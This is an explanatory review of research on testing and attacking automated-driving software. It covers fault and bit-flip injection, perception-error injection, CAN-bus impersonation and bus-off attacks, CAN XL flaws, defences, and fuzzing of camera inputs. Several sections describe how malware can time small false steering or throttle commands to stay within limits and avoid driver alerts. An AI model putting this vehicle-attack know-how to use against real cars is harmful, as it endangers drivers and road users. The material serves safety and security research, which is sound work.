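Here *d*safe is the greatest distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*stop is the distance it needs to stop at its maximum comfortable deceleration. Jha and colleagues calculate the margin along the road and sideways, where the lane boundary counts as an obstacle. The car is safe if both margins are above zero.

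On a straight road the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. Suppose that a car has 90 metres available and brakes at 6 m/s²:

at 30 m/s: δ = 90 − 30² / (2 × 6) = 90 − 75 = 15 m

at 34 m/s: δ = 90 − 34² / (2 × 6) = 90 − 96.3 = −6.3 m

A fault that raises the speed from 30 to 34 m/s therefore turns a margin of 15 metres into a shortfall of about 6 metres. The car could still stop in 90 metres and avoid a crash by braking at 6.4 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. If it brakes at only 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 31 km/h.

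One frame of extra throttle cannot add 4 m/s, however. If the fault adds 3 m/s² of acceleration for one frame at DriveFI's 7.5 frames a second, the car gains 0.4 m/s and its stopping distance grows by about 2 metres. A fault this short is dangerous only if the margin is almost gone already, as in Jha and colleagues' main example. Another vehicle changes lane in front of the car at 33.5 m/s, cutting the margin from 20 metres to 2, and DriveFI then raises the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6.

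The definition of *d*safe is somewhat unclear for moving traffic. Jha and colleagues formally define it as the distance the car can travel without a collision, but later in the paper they treat it as the present distance to the nearest object in the car's path. The two are the same for a parked vehicle. For the lorry 45 metres ahead, moving at 20 m/s, the present distance gives a margin of 45 − 75 = −30 metres, although gentle braking would be enough to avoid a collision. If the lorry also brakes at 6 m/s², it travels another 33 metres before it stops, so the formal definition gives a *d*safe of 78 metres and a margin of about 3 metres.

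### Predicting what a fault will do

DriveFI predicts which faults would make the margin negative so that it doesn't have to simulate every possible fault. It uses a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable's value depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The variables include the objects around the car, the planner's raw commands, the smoothed commands, and the car's speed and heading. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving stack and from one time step to the next.

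Each variable has a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables it depends on. Jha and colleagues fitted the weights to simulated drives, some without faults and some with random faults. They needed the drives with faults because some variables hardly change in normal driving, so fault-free data alone would not show the effect of an extreme value.

Correlations from normal driving would give misleading predictions about faults. Full throttle normally goes with an open road, so it might look like a sign of safety, but a fault can force full throttle when the road is not open. DriveFI therefore treats the fault *f* as an intervention, written do(*f*), which fixes the faulty variable at its new value and removes only the arrows leading into it. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep their values from the golden run.

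The network then gives the car's most likely speed, heading and steering angle one step later, and from these DriveFI calculates a new stopping distance and margin. It marks a fault as critical if:

δ > 0 without the fault, and δ ≤ 0 under do(*f*)

Only the critical faults go on to the simulator and, unlike in fuzzing, the results do not guide the search.

### What DriveFI found

Jha and colleagues tested fault injection on Apollo in three city scenarios. Each scenario had 2,400 possible injection times and 41 fault types, giving 98,400 possible single faults. At nine minutes a run, simulating all of them would take 615 days per scenario.

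DriveFI picked out 561 critical faults in less than four hours. Simulating them took about 54 hours, and 460 of the faults (82%) caused a hazard. Of these hazards, 95% were accidents involving a pedestrian and the rest were lane violations.

The dangerous faults clustered in 68 of the 7,200 moments. In one typical moment, DriveFI erased or relabelled a pedestrian just as the software first registered them. In another, DriveFI made the car accelerate as it started to brake. DriveFI found no critical faults in the scenario with nothing in the car's path. The throttle value accounted for 24% of the critical faults, the input to the final controller for 18%, and the label that sensor fusion gave an obstacle for 15%.

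The paper gives a speed-up of 3,690 times, based on 615 days versus four hours. But the 615 days cover only one scenario, while the four hours cover three and leave out the 54 hours of simulation. Correcting for both gives a speed-up of about 760 times.

The comparison between 561 critical faults and none from random injection also slightly overstates the method's advantage. The 460 confirmed hazards are about one in 640 of all the possible faults in the three scenarios, so 5,000 random picks from those faults should have found about eight. The random experiments found none partly because many of them tested different faults on a different driving stack. Even so, at one hazard per 640 runs and nine minutes per run, random injection would take about four days of computing per hazard, whereas DriveFI needed under eight minutes.

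The 82% is the share of DriveFI's warnings that were right. The number of dangerous faults it missed is unknown, because nobody simulated the other faults exhaustively. A method that predicts only one step ahead is likely to miss errors that build up slowly, such as a small mistake in a tracked vehicle's velocity.

### Bit flips in openpilot's neural network

Later work moved the search inside the neural network. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues looked for critical fault sites in the networks of openpilot and a research driving agent (*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, 2024). Zhao, Zhang and colleagues built on that work and also chose when to inject faults (*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026).

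They corrupted the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Radiation, low voltage or, in some circumstances, an attacker can flip a bit in a weight. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. In a common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than a millionth, while flipping the first bit of the exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits.

There are more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, too many to test them all. Zhao and colleagues first estimated each weight's importance as (*gw*)², where *w* is the weight and *g* measures how strongly a small change in the weight affects the error in the predicted path. They kept the top 100 weights and tested candidate bit flips one at a time on recorded drives. They kept the flip that bent the predicted path furthest in the chosen direction, then searched for a second one. In CARLA, they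 activated the flips either at a random time or at a dangerous moment, such as when a gap was short and shrinking.

| Bits | Moment | Too close to vehicle ahead | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
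| Selected | Dangerous | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Which bits were flipped mattered far more than when they were flipped. This makes sense because a flipped weight stays wrong frame after frame, so the car eventually reaches a situation where the error is dangerous. Faults that steered the car to the right led to a hazard after an average of 1.3 seconds, which leaves a supervising driver very little time to react. The method also worked on a newer, redesigned version of openpilot, where 27.5% of runs in two scenarios ended in a forward collision.

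None of this means that a cosmic ray has a large chance of causing a crash. For accidental faults the rows with random bits are the relevant ones, and they are almost identical to fault-free driving. The rows with selected bits show what an attacker could achieve who can choose the bits. Zhao and colleagues flip two bits because standard error-correcting memory repairs one. Such memory usually still detects a double flip, so the experiment also assumes that the car carries on driving without reloading the damaged weights. (Attackers can time false commands to openpilot in a similar way without touching its neural network.)

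### Injecting errors in what the car perceives

Another approach simulates perception errors regardless of their source. A dirty lens, a failed processor and a poorly trained detector can all make a car miss a vehicle, and the planner receives the same wrong list of objects in each case. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, first released in 2025, that alters this list just before it reaches the planner. Its term for the altered perceptions is "hallucinations".

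The simulated car has to cross a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approach from the side at up to 54 km/h. The car predicts when a gap will open and adjusts its speed to use it. Of the study's 18,356 valid runs, 8,695 had no fault injection.

| Hallucination | What the planner receives | Odds of collision compared with no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One vehicle is absent | 5.20 |
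| Blind region | All vehicles in part of the view are absent | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appear rotated from their true positions | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A vehicle that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | Positions from 0.29 or 0.58 seconds ago | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | Distances to the junction are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Across all six types, the odds of a collision with injection were 3.09 times the odds without it. Roughly one run in a hundred ended in a collision without injection, so this odds ratio corresponds to about three or four in a hundred with it.

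Effects vary widely around these averages, depending on the layout of the junction. A 25-degree drift to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while drifts to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect either, but 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Hiding or inventing the third vehicle in the queue reduced the odds to about a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the traffic in this one scenario, so the ranking of the six types could change at another junction.

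They also report that injection cut the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, but that figure does not fit the experiment's design. For "permanent" hallucinations, the software decides once, at the start of a run, whether the hallucination will occur. The probability was 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, with roughly equal numbers of runs at each, so only about 18% of these runs should have contained a hallucination. The average closest distance across all these runs was 1.73 metres lower than without injection. Even if the closest distance had been zero in every run with a hallucination, the average would have fallen by only about 1.6 metres (0.18 × 8.62). Something else must have differed between the runs with and without injection.

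The collision results look sounder, since probabilities of 1% and 5% produced no significant increase. They may understate the danger, because permanent hallucinations multiplied the odds of collision by 3.86 even though most of those runs contained no hallucination. This implies a collision in roughly 15 to 20% of the runs that did contain one. Nascimento and colleagues do not report how many hallucinations occurred, and they recommend that future studies do.

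### When the simulated fault or sensor is unrealistic

A simulated crash shows that the injected error is enough to cause a crash in that simulator. Whether it would cause one on a road depends on how closely it resembles a real error, and the simulation can overstate or understate the risk.

Some fault models overstate how often hardware faults affect software. The graphics-processor injector in DriveFI changes values that the program has just calculated, so it leaves out real faults that would land in unused circuits or disappear before they reached the software. Jha and colleagues planned to compare Kayotee's emulated faults with those in processors exposed to a particle beam, which would measure this bias directly.

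Other injected faults are too mild or have unrealistic timing. In Nascimento and colleagues' "intermittent" runs, the software decides again about every 15 milliseconds whether the hallucination occurs. At a probability of 10%, a vehicle flickers but almost never vanishes for half a second, whereas a real detector that fails on a vehicle in low sun may miss it for several seconds. Their perception module also starts from the simulator's true positions, with some sensor error added. It contains no trained detector, whose mistakes would depend on light or shape.

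The computer is a third source of error. Driving software that finishes each calculation on time on a powerful workstation may run late in a car, where it shares a smaller processor. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing addresses this by running the software on the kind of computer a car would carry, connected to a simulated world. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) used such a setup to delay camera images until the software had to discard some of them.

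A modular driving stack completed 97% of its overtaking runs with 1% of frames lost, but only 55% with 10% lost. The same increase in frame loss reduced its success at following another vehicle only from 99.6% to 94%. A fault rate that is tolerable in one manoeuvre can therefore cause frequent failures in another, and a campaign that tested only car-following would have missed the failures in overtaking.

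Building these tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them. They estimate that it cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests reproduced the main trends on combinations of scenario and fault that were absent from its training data. The largest discrepancy was in the most dangerous case, overtaking with 10% of frames lost, where the generated tests gave a success rate of 62% instead of 55%.

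## Attacks that alter messages inside the vehicle

An attacker who controls one computer inside a car can send false messages to the other computers, which can do little to check them. This gives the attacker some of the freedom of a tester in a simulator, who can overwrite any value at any moment.

Classic CAN cannot verify senders, so a unit that receives a message with the radar's identifier treats the contents as a radar reading. Serag distinguishes two ways of exploiting this. In impersonation, the attacker transmits under another unit's identifier. The real unit usually keeps transmitting too, so receivers get two conflicting streams of messages. In fabrication, the attacker takes over the unit that produces a value and changes it there, so the message has the correct sender and timing but false content.

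Driver-assistance software usually checks that values are in a sensible range, but this check does not catch a false distance of 90 metres when the true distance is 45 metres, because both are within the range.

### False commands to openpilot

In *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) assumed that malware had entered openpilot, for example through a tampered software update. The malware reads the messages that openpilot's modules exchange, which give the car's speed, the lane lines and the distance to the vehicle ahead. It then alters the throttle, brake and steering commands before they reach the car.

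In the experiments, openpilot drove a simulated car in CARLA at 60 mph towards a slower vehicle 50, 70 or 100 metres ahead. In the four scenarios, that vehicle held 35 mph, held 50 mph, slowed from 50 to 35 mph or sped up from 35 to 50 mph. The six attacks were false acceleration, false braking, steering left, steering right, acceleration with steering, and braking with steering. Each combination of attack, scenario and starting distance ran 20 times, for a total of 1,440 runs.

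The rules for when to act came from a hazard analysis of the kind that Rubaiyat and colleagues had used to guide their fault injection. It works backwards from an accident to the dangerous state that precedes it, and from there to the command that would produce that state in a given situation:

| Situation | False command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Headway is short (below 2 to 3 seconds) and the gap is closing | Accelerate | Too close to the vehicle ahead |
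| Headway is long, the gap is not closing and the car is moving at speed | Brake | Stops for no reason |
| Car is almost touching the left edge of its lane, at speed | Steer left | Leaves the lane |
| Car is almost touching the right edge of its lane, at speed | Steer right | Leaves the lane |

Anyone who knows what adaptive cruise control and lane centring do could write this table, and it needs no training data.

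The malware also keeps its commands small. Openpilot limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s² so that a driver has time to react to a mistake. The false commands stay within those limits and within a limit on steering changes. The malware predicts the car's speed one step ahead to keep the car from exceeding the driver's chosen speed by more than 10%.

Small commands can still do harm at the wrong moment. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 45 metres behind a lorry doing 20 m/s, an extra 2 m/s² of acceleration takes it to the 10% limit, 33 m/s, after 1.5 seconds. By then the gap is about 28 metres and is closing at 13 m/s. To avoid the lorry by braking at 6 m/s², the driver must start braking within about 2.5 seconds of the start of the attack. If the car had held its speed, the driver would have had about 3.7 seconds.

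### Does the timing matter?

Zhou and colleagues compared their strategy with attacks in which the start, the duration or both were random. The random durations were between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. The strategy with both random had 14,400 runs, and each of the others had 1,440.

| Start | Duration | Size of commands | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident | Hazard and no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
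| Random | Random | Fixed, larger | 39.8% | 22.9% | 21.4% |
| Random | 2.5 seconds | Fixed, larger | 53.5% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| By the rules | Random | Fixed, larger | 26.9% | 23.1% | 15.9% |
| By the rules | By the rules | Fixed, larger | 76.6% | 55.0% | Not reported |
| By the rules | By the rules | Within the stricter limits | 83.4% | 44.5% | 83.1% |

The main result is the 83.4% in the last row, but the fourth row is a fairer test of timing because its commands are the same size as those in the random attacks. The attacks in that row still caused clearly more hazards than the random ones. Oddly, the attacks in the third row, which started at a dangerous moment but lasted for a random time, caused fewer hazards than attacks with random start times and durations. Zhou and colleagues do not explain why.

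Duration probably explains much of the advantage. No random attack lasted longer than 2.5 seconds, but the small acceleration commands in the last row took 5 seconds on average to produce a hazard. When Zhou and colleagues examined acceleration attacks more closely, they found that an attack had to start inside a critical window and last at least 1.5 seconds.

The type of attack made a large difference too. Steering right caused an accident in all 240 runs, and the hazard before each accident arose after 1.4 seconds on average. Steering left caused one accident in 240 runs. The car had started in a lane close to the right-hand guardrail, on a road that curved left, so these figures reflect the scene as much as the steering direction. False braking produced a hazard in 96% of runs but no collisions.

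The simulated driver reacts 2.5 seconds after an alert or an anomaly. An anomaly means braking, acceleration or steering beyond openpilot's limits, or a speed more than 10% above the chosen speed. Because the small commands stay within these limits, the driver had almost nothing to notice and prevented only one hazard across all runs. A real driver would also see the gap shrinking or the guardrail approaching. Seeing this might help against a five-second acceleration attack, but hardly against steering that creates a hazard in 1.4 seconds.

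Openpilot's forward collision warning never sounded because it depends on how hard openpilot is braking, and the attack kept the brake command below the threshold. The simulation left out automatic emergency braking and the firmware checks in the device that connects openpilot to the car, although the small commands would have passed those checks.

### RoboTack: learning when to attack

*ML-Driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) had already presented another way to choose when to attack. Its malware, RoboTack, alters camera data so that a tracked vehicle or pedestrian seems to move into the car's path, move out of it or disappear. A neural network predicts how much the car's safety margin would shrink if the attack began now, and RoboTack starts only when the predicted margin is small enough. In simulated drives, it caused accidents in 52.6% of runs and forced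 emergency braking 33 times as often as random attacks did.

These accident rates are not comparable with openpilot's because the driving software and scenarios were different. Zhou and colleagues point out that learned methods need a great deal of data from random fault injection, while their rules need none. RoboTack's advantage is that it does not alter the commands. The planner computes them correctly from a false picture of the road, so a check that compares the plan with the resulting commands would not detect the attack.

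### What the driver, the brakes and the firmware can stop

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) added the safeguards that Zhou and colleagues had left out. The study used a newer version of openpilot (0.9.7) and a different simulator, MetaDrive. The car approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios, including a vehicle cutting in and a lead vehicle braking to a stop.

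The attacks change numbers output by openpilot's neural network. One falsifies the distance to the vehicle ahead, by 10 metres at first and by up to 38 metres when the vehicle is close. Another alters the curve that the car should follow by 3%. A third does both. Chen and colleagues took the sizes of these errors from earlier experiments with deceptive patches on vehicles and roads, so their experiment assumes that the deception works and measures its effects. Malware inside the car could make the same changes.

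They tested three safeguards:

- A simulated driver brakes or steers 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger. This driver, unlike the earlier one, notices a gap shorter than a car's length and a lane line less than half a metre away.
- Firmware limits block commands above 2 m/s² of acceleration or 3.5 m/s² of braking.
- Automatic emergency braking acts on time to collision, which it calculates either from the corrupted distance or from a separate sensor that the attack does not reach.

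The table gives the share of runs that ended in an accident, calculated from the prevention rates in the paper. Each attack had 120 runs.

| Safeguards | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emergency braking, corrupted data | 81% | 60% | 74% |
| Emergency braking, separate sensor | 0% | 59% | 58% |
| Driver | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Driver and firmware limits | 55% | 54% | 62% |
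| Driver, limits and emergency braking, corrupted data | 49% | 53% | 50% |
| Driver, limits and emergency braking, separate sensor | 0% | 47% | 48% |

(The 60% for the driver alone is uncertain, as the collisions and lane departures listed for that case add up to only 52%.)

The emergency brake's data source matters most when an attack falsifies the distance. The brake prevented every accident when it had a separate sensor, but fewer than one in five when it used the corrupted data. Some production cars have a separate sensor for the brake, while in others it relies on the same perception output as the cruise control.

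The perfect score is also partly due to very early braking. In the simulation, the brake applies 90% of its force once the time to collision in seconds falls below the car's speed in m/s divided by 3.8. At 30 m/s, that threshold is 7.9 seconds. Behind a lorry doing 20 m/s, the car would therefore brake almost fully at a gap of 79 metres, when a deceleration of 0.6 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. Few drivers would accept that, and a production system that braked later would probably prevent fewer accidents.

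Firmware limits predictably did little against the single attacks, because when false data shows a clear road, the car can accelerate into the vehicle in front without issuing an unusual command. Accidents caused by a false curve were harder to prevent than those caused by a false distance because the car leaves its lane so quickly. Emergency braking was not designed to prevent lane departures, but it still prevented about 40% of the false-curve accidents because the car was often closing on the vehicle ahead and the brake stopped it before it left the lane.

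The last column shows that safeguards can interfere with each other. Under the combined attack, the accident rate was 31% with the driver as the only safeguard, but about 50% with all three. Chen and colleagues attribute this to emergency braking, which takes priority over the driver in their simulation and so overrides steering that might have kept the car in its lane. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the accident rate was even higher (62%) with the driver and firmware limits but no emergency braking. Perhaps the limits weakened the driver's corrections.

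When Chen and colleagues cut the driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 1 second, the driver prevented 78% of false-curve accidents, up from 48%. With a reaction time of 3.5 seconds, the driver prevented only 40%. They also tested a neural network that takes over when openpilot's commands differ too much from its own. The network had uncorrupted data and prevented nearly all the forward collisions that a false distance would have caused, but the car left its lane in 66% of those runs.

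Openpilot also had an accident in 12 of the 120 runs without an attack, ten of them when the lead vehicle braked to a stop. So some of the accidents in the table would have happened without an attack.

### Whole cars in 2010 and 2015

Researchers had taken control of real cars from the inside well before these simulations. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Koscher, Czeskis and colleagues connected a laptop to a production car's diagnostic port. They could stop the engine, brake individual wheels and prevent the driver from braking. They repeated some of these attacks on a car moving along a disused runway.

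They found many of the commands by fuzzing, that is, by sending partly random messages and watching what the car did. The range of valid CAN messages is small enough for this to work without a full understanding of any one unit.

The test oracle in this kind of fuzzing is often a physical response, such as a light coming on, a lock opening or a unit ceasing to answer. Fuzzing can also help researchers interpret a manufacturer's secret message formats, especially alongside recordings of normal traffic. Malformed messages reveal a different kind of weakness. Serag notes that the CAN standard does not fully specify how a receiver should handle errors such as an incorrect stated message length, so units may react differently.

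Fuzzing a parked car can miss effects that appear only when driving, because many functions work only at certain speeds or in certain gears. A message that does nothing in a workshop may matter on a motorway, or vice versa.

Koscher and colleagues needed a cable for these experiments, but in 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They got in through its entertainment system and sent messages on the CAN bus from there. They interfered with the transmission and the brakes from miles away, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Their control of the steering was much more limited because it relied on the parking assistant, which worked only in reverse and at low speed.

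A year later, again connected by cable, they overcame this limit by first disabling the legitimate control unit, so that its messages no longer contradicted theirs. Both demonstrations are now only of historical interest for the particular cars involved, but they show why an attacker might want to silence a unit as well as imitate it.

### How error handling can silence a unit

CAN removes faulty units from the bus to stop them from disrupting other units' messages. Each unit keeps a count of its own transmission errors, and every failed transmission adds 8. When the count exceeds 127, the unit may still transmit, but under stricter rules. When it exceeds 255, the unit enters a state called *bus-off* and stops taking part. A unit that starts from zero goes silent after 32 failures in a row, since 32 × 8 = 256.

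Because the count does not record who caused an error, an attacker who corrupts a healthy unit's messages can raise its count until the unit disconnects itself. According to Serag, the first practical version of this attack needed about 20 rounds of collisions, and later versions need only one. Some of these work from an ordinary control unit that the attacker has compromised remotely, with no added hardware.

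*Exposing New Vulnerabilities of Error Handling Mechanism in CAN* (2021) describes three further flaws in the standard and combines them into one attack. The attack lets someone who knows nothing about the car's internals map its bus, identify a safety-critical unit, silence it and keep it from recovering. It worked on a test bench and on a real car.

For driver assistance, a unit that stops sending messages is less dangerous than one that sends false ones, provided that the software detects the loss. If radar messages stop, the cruise control can switch itself off and alert the driver. If an attacker replaces the real radar messages with false ones, the messages continue without a gap, and no second stream conflicts with them.

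### Seven flaws in CAN XL

Cars now produce far more data than classic CAN can carry, and CAN XL is its likely successor. A CAN XL message can hold up to 2,048 bytes instead of eight, according to CAN in Automation's *CAN XL (extended data-field length)*. Few production cars use CAN XL yet.

*A Formal Security Analysis of CAN XL*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, analyses the new standard's rules for sending messages and handling errors and identifies seven previously unknown security flaws. The researchers confirmed all seven in commercial CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a bench that imitates a vehicle's network. They also found that these core rules keep every known weakness of the older versions. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) summarises the work.

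An attacker who already controls one computer on the network could:

- intercept a message and replace it
- take a chosen computer offline
- send different information to different systems
- disrupt communication on the network.

Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on classic CAN. The flaws are in the standard, so every device that follows it has them.

It is reasonable to infer that these attacks could affect driver assistance, but the demonstrations used a bench rather than a moving car, so they do not show how a particular assistance system would respond. They also do not show how an attacker would get into the vehicle. Georgia Tech expects CAN XL to become the main network for these systems and warns that attackers could take over key functions. For instance, if the planner and the emergency brake received different distances to the same lorry,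 the vehicle might compare the two values too late or not at all.

The researchers proposed changes to the standard's rules that would prevent several of the attacks, and one manufacturer has released a fix for its device. Changing the standard now would cost much less than changing it after millions of cars carry the hardware.

Serag's comparison of the standards had suggested part of this. CAN XL lets a unit turn off error handling, which probably prevents others from forcing it into bus-off. However, a malicious unit can do the same, and other units then cannot defend themselves by forcing it off the bus.

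### If an attacker is already inside, does finesse matter?

One objection is that an attacker who can write to the steering and brakes already controls the car and doesn't need hazard tables or small commands. The results from openpilot partly support this. Steering right caused an accident in every run, with both larger and small commands. The overall accident rate was lower with small commands, at 44.5% compared with 55%.

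Small commands made attacks more effective when the driver had time to react, so they matter most for attacks on speed and much less for a sudden turn of the wheel. False braking led to a hazard in 41% of runs with larger commands, because the simulated driver often stepped in, and in 96% with small ones. The number of runs with an alert fell from 142 to 4 with small commands.

Access to the network often does not give an attacker control, which is another weakness in the objection. Gateways separate parts of the network, openpilot's firmware rejects commands outside its limits, and Miller and Valasek could not steer the Jeep at speed until they had disabled another unit. Such checks force an attacker to send commands that look normal, unless the attacker enters the network at a point beyond them.

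How much an attack needs to be hidden also depends on the attacker's aims. A thief who reaches the bus through a gap behind a headlight doesn't care who notices afterwards. Malware spread to thousands of cars through an update has to stay hidden until it acts, and its author may want the crash to look like a driver's mistake. It is unknown how well small commands would achieve that, because neither openpilot study used human drivers or asked a crash investigator to look at the data.

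### Authentication and intrusion detection

Message authentication adds the missing proof of who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message, and the receiver checks it. A classic CAN message holds only 64 bits, and the industry group AUTOSAR suggests using 24 for the code, which leaves 40 for data. An attacker who guesses a 24-bit code has one chance in about 16.8 million of being right, so the code offers real protection against outsiders.

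Message authentication offers much less protection against a compromised unit than against an outsider. Every unit needs to read broadcast messages, so the simplest scheme gives a group of units the same key, and any one of them can then impersonate the others. Separate keys for each pair of units avoid this but require several versions of each message. Serag formally checked CANsec, the security layer in development for CAN XL, and found that it also keeps outsiders out but does not stop one member of the group from impersonating another.

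No arrangement of keys prevents fabrication, because malware can alter a command before the software signs it, and the authentication code will then be correct. Serag also considered a hypothetical bus with perfect confidentiality, reliable access and unforgeable senders. Six of the 14 attacks compared were still possible on it, including sending false data from a compromised unit.

Intrusion detection systems look for signs of an attack in the message traffic. Some monitor timing, since many messages arrive at fixed intervals and an impersonator adds extra ones. Others measure small voltage differences between units to identify which one sent a message. These methods are suited to detecting impersonation, but they would have little to detect in the attack on openpilot if the altered commands left the usual device at the usual time.

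False alarms are a severe practical constraint on intrusion detection. *can logic Automotive Intrusion Detection via Temporal Logic* gives the example of a detector that wrongly flags one message in 10,000. A car's network can carry a million messages in five to ten minutes, so this detector would raise a false alarm about every three to six seconds. The paper proposes looking instead for events that should practically never happen without an attack.

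A monitor that detects an attack can destroy the suspicious message before receivers accept it, or force the offending unit into bus-off. Even when the alarm is correct, forcing a unit into bus-off is risky if that unit is the brake controller, which may be sending a few malicious messages among many that the car needs. Defences against attacks that block communication are especially scarce. Of the 107 papers with defences that Serag reviewed, 88 mainly protect the integrity of messages and only 5 mainly protect their availability.

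To detect a message that is well-formed but false, a defence has to compare it with what the car is doing. *Stateful Behavior Inference and Runtime Enforcement for Vehicle Network Security* (2025) describes a system that learns the expected sequence of behaviour in particular driving situations and enforces it while the car runs. Its evaluation used a Toyota Prius and a driving simulator. The hazard table from the openpilot attack could also be used for defence, in a monitor that blocks acceleration whenever headway is short and the gap is closing. The monitor would need its own trustworthy measurement of the gap, because if it used the distance that the attacker had falsified, it would fail in the same way as Chen and colleagues' emergency brake.

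## Fuzzing of camera and LiDAR inputs

Testers use a program to search for images and point clouds that might make a car misjudge the lorry ahead, because nobody can list them all. The hazard rules behind the attacks on openpilot, by contrast, cover a handful of dangerous situations that an engineer can list in advance.

### The search loop

Most fuzzers for driving systems run some version of this loop:

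```
pool = seed inputs
while time remains:
    parent = pick from pool, favouring good scores
    child  = mutate(parent)
    result = run the driving system on child
    if oracle(result) finds a failure:
        save child as a finding
    if score(result) is closer to failure than before:
        add child to pool
```

A seed is an ordinary input, such as a recorded photo, a LiDAR scan or a complete simulated drive. Suppose the seed is the drive behind the lorry and the score is the smallest gap between the two vehicles. If a dimmer sky cuts that gap from 30 metres to 24, the fuzzer keeps the dim version and alters it again, perhaps by making the lorry brake. Many fuzzers also combine two inputs that scored well, taking the weather from one and the traffic from the other.

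The fuzzing loop needs a score as well as an oracle. An oracle only reports whether a run passed or failed, and nearly every run of a decent driving system passes, so the results give the search no direction. A score shows which of two harmless runs came closer to harm. Having a score matters more for cars than for ordinary programs because each run is so slow. A fuzzer can often feed a small program thousands of inputs a second, whereas one of DriveFI's simulated drives took nine minutes.

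### Deciding that a car has gone wrong

A fuzzer that checked only for program crashes would miss most dangerous driving. It would also report program crashes that do no harm because a backup takes over.

A collision is better evidence, but it appears only in a closed loop, and another driver may have caused it. Besides, a car that refuses to move rarely hits anything. Researchers therefore use other oracles:

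| Oracle | Reports a failure when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic relation | A change that shouldn't matter alters the output too much | Some changes should matter a little |
| Disagreement between models | Similar models give different answers to one input | Misses errors that all the models share |
| Safety distance | The car has less room than it needs to stop | Misses excessive caution |
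| Traffic rules | The car speeds, runs a red light or crosses a line | Misses driving that is legal but poor |

A *metamorphic relation* is a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, adding fog to a photo doesn't change the direction of the road, so a car should steer in much the same direction for both versions. With such a rule, the tester doesn't have to work out a new correct answer for every altered image. The advantage of safety distance is that it shrinks gradually, so it can also serve as the score.

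### DeepXplore: three models and their disagreements

Two early tools shaped this field, though the networks they tested are now outdated. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. It changes an image step by step to make one network's prediction diverge from the others'. The method is white-box because it must calculate how each pixel affects the networks' outputs.

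In the driving tests, DeepXplore could only brighten or darken the whole image. Other settings added black rectangles to imitate dirt or someone covering part of the lens. From 2,000 seed images, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 differences for each network. In one example, a slightly darker image made a network steer right, into a guardrail, when it should have turned left.

All three networks were variants of one Nvidia design, and Pei and colleagues trained them on the same data. The networks probably shared many errors, which this oracle cannot detect.

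DeepXplore also introduced a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. A *neuron* is one of the network's small computing units, and it counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates / all neurons

DeepXplore adapts an idea from ordinary software testing, where engineers check which lines of code their tests have run. Engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network from that check. Ten random images ran every line of the driving networks' code but activated only 2.5 to 3.9% of their neurons. DeepXplore therefore looks for images that activate neurons earlier tests missed, as well as images that make the networks disagree.

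### DeepTest: rain, fog and an allowed steering error

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) replaced disagreement between networks with a metamorphic relation, so it could test one network at a time. It used nine kinds of image change, including rain, fog, blur, brightness and small rotations. The search combined two changes at a time, kept the result if it activated new neurons, and then tried the successful changes again. In the image-processing part of one network, Chauffeur, neuron coverage rose from 46% with the original 100 images to 88%.

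Two slightly different steering angles can both be safe, so the relation needs an allowance. A network passes if:

(human's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × (its mean squared error on the original images)

Tian and colleagues mainly used λ = 5. Chauffeur's mean squared error was 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so the allowance is √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or about 14 degrees. This wide allowance reduces false alarms but lets smaller errors go undetected.

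DeepTest reported 6,339 errors in three networks that had done well in a public competition:

| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Combinations from the guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 |

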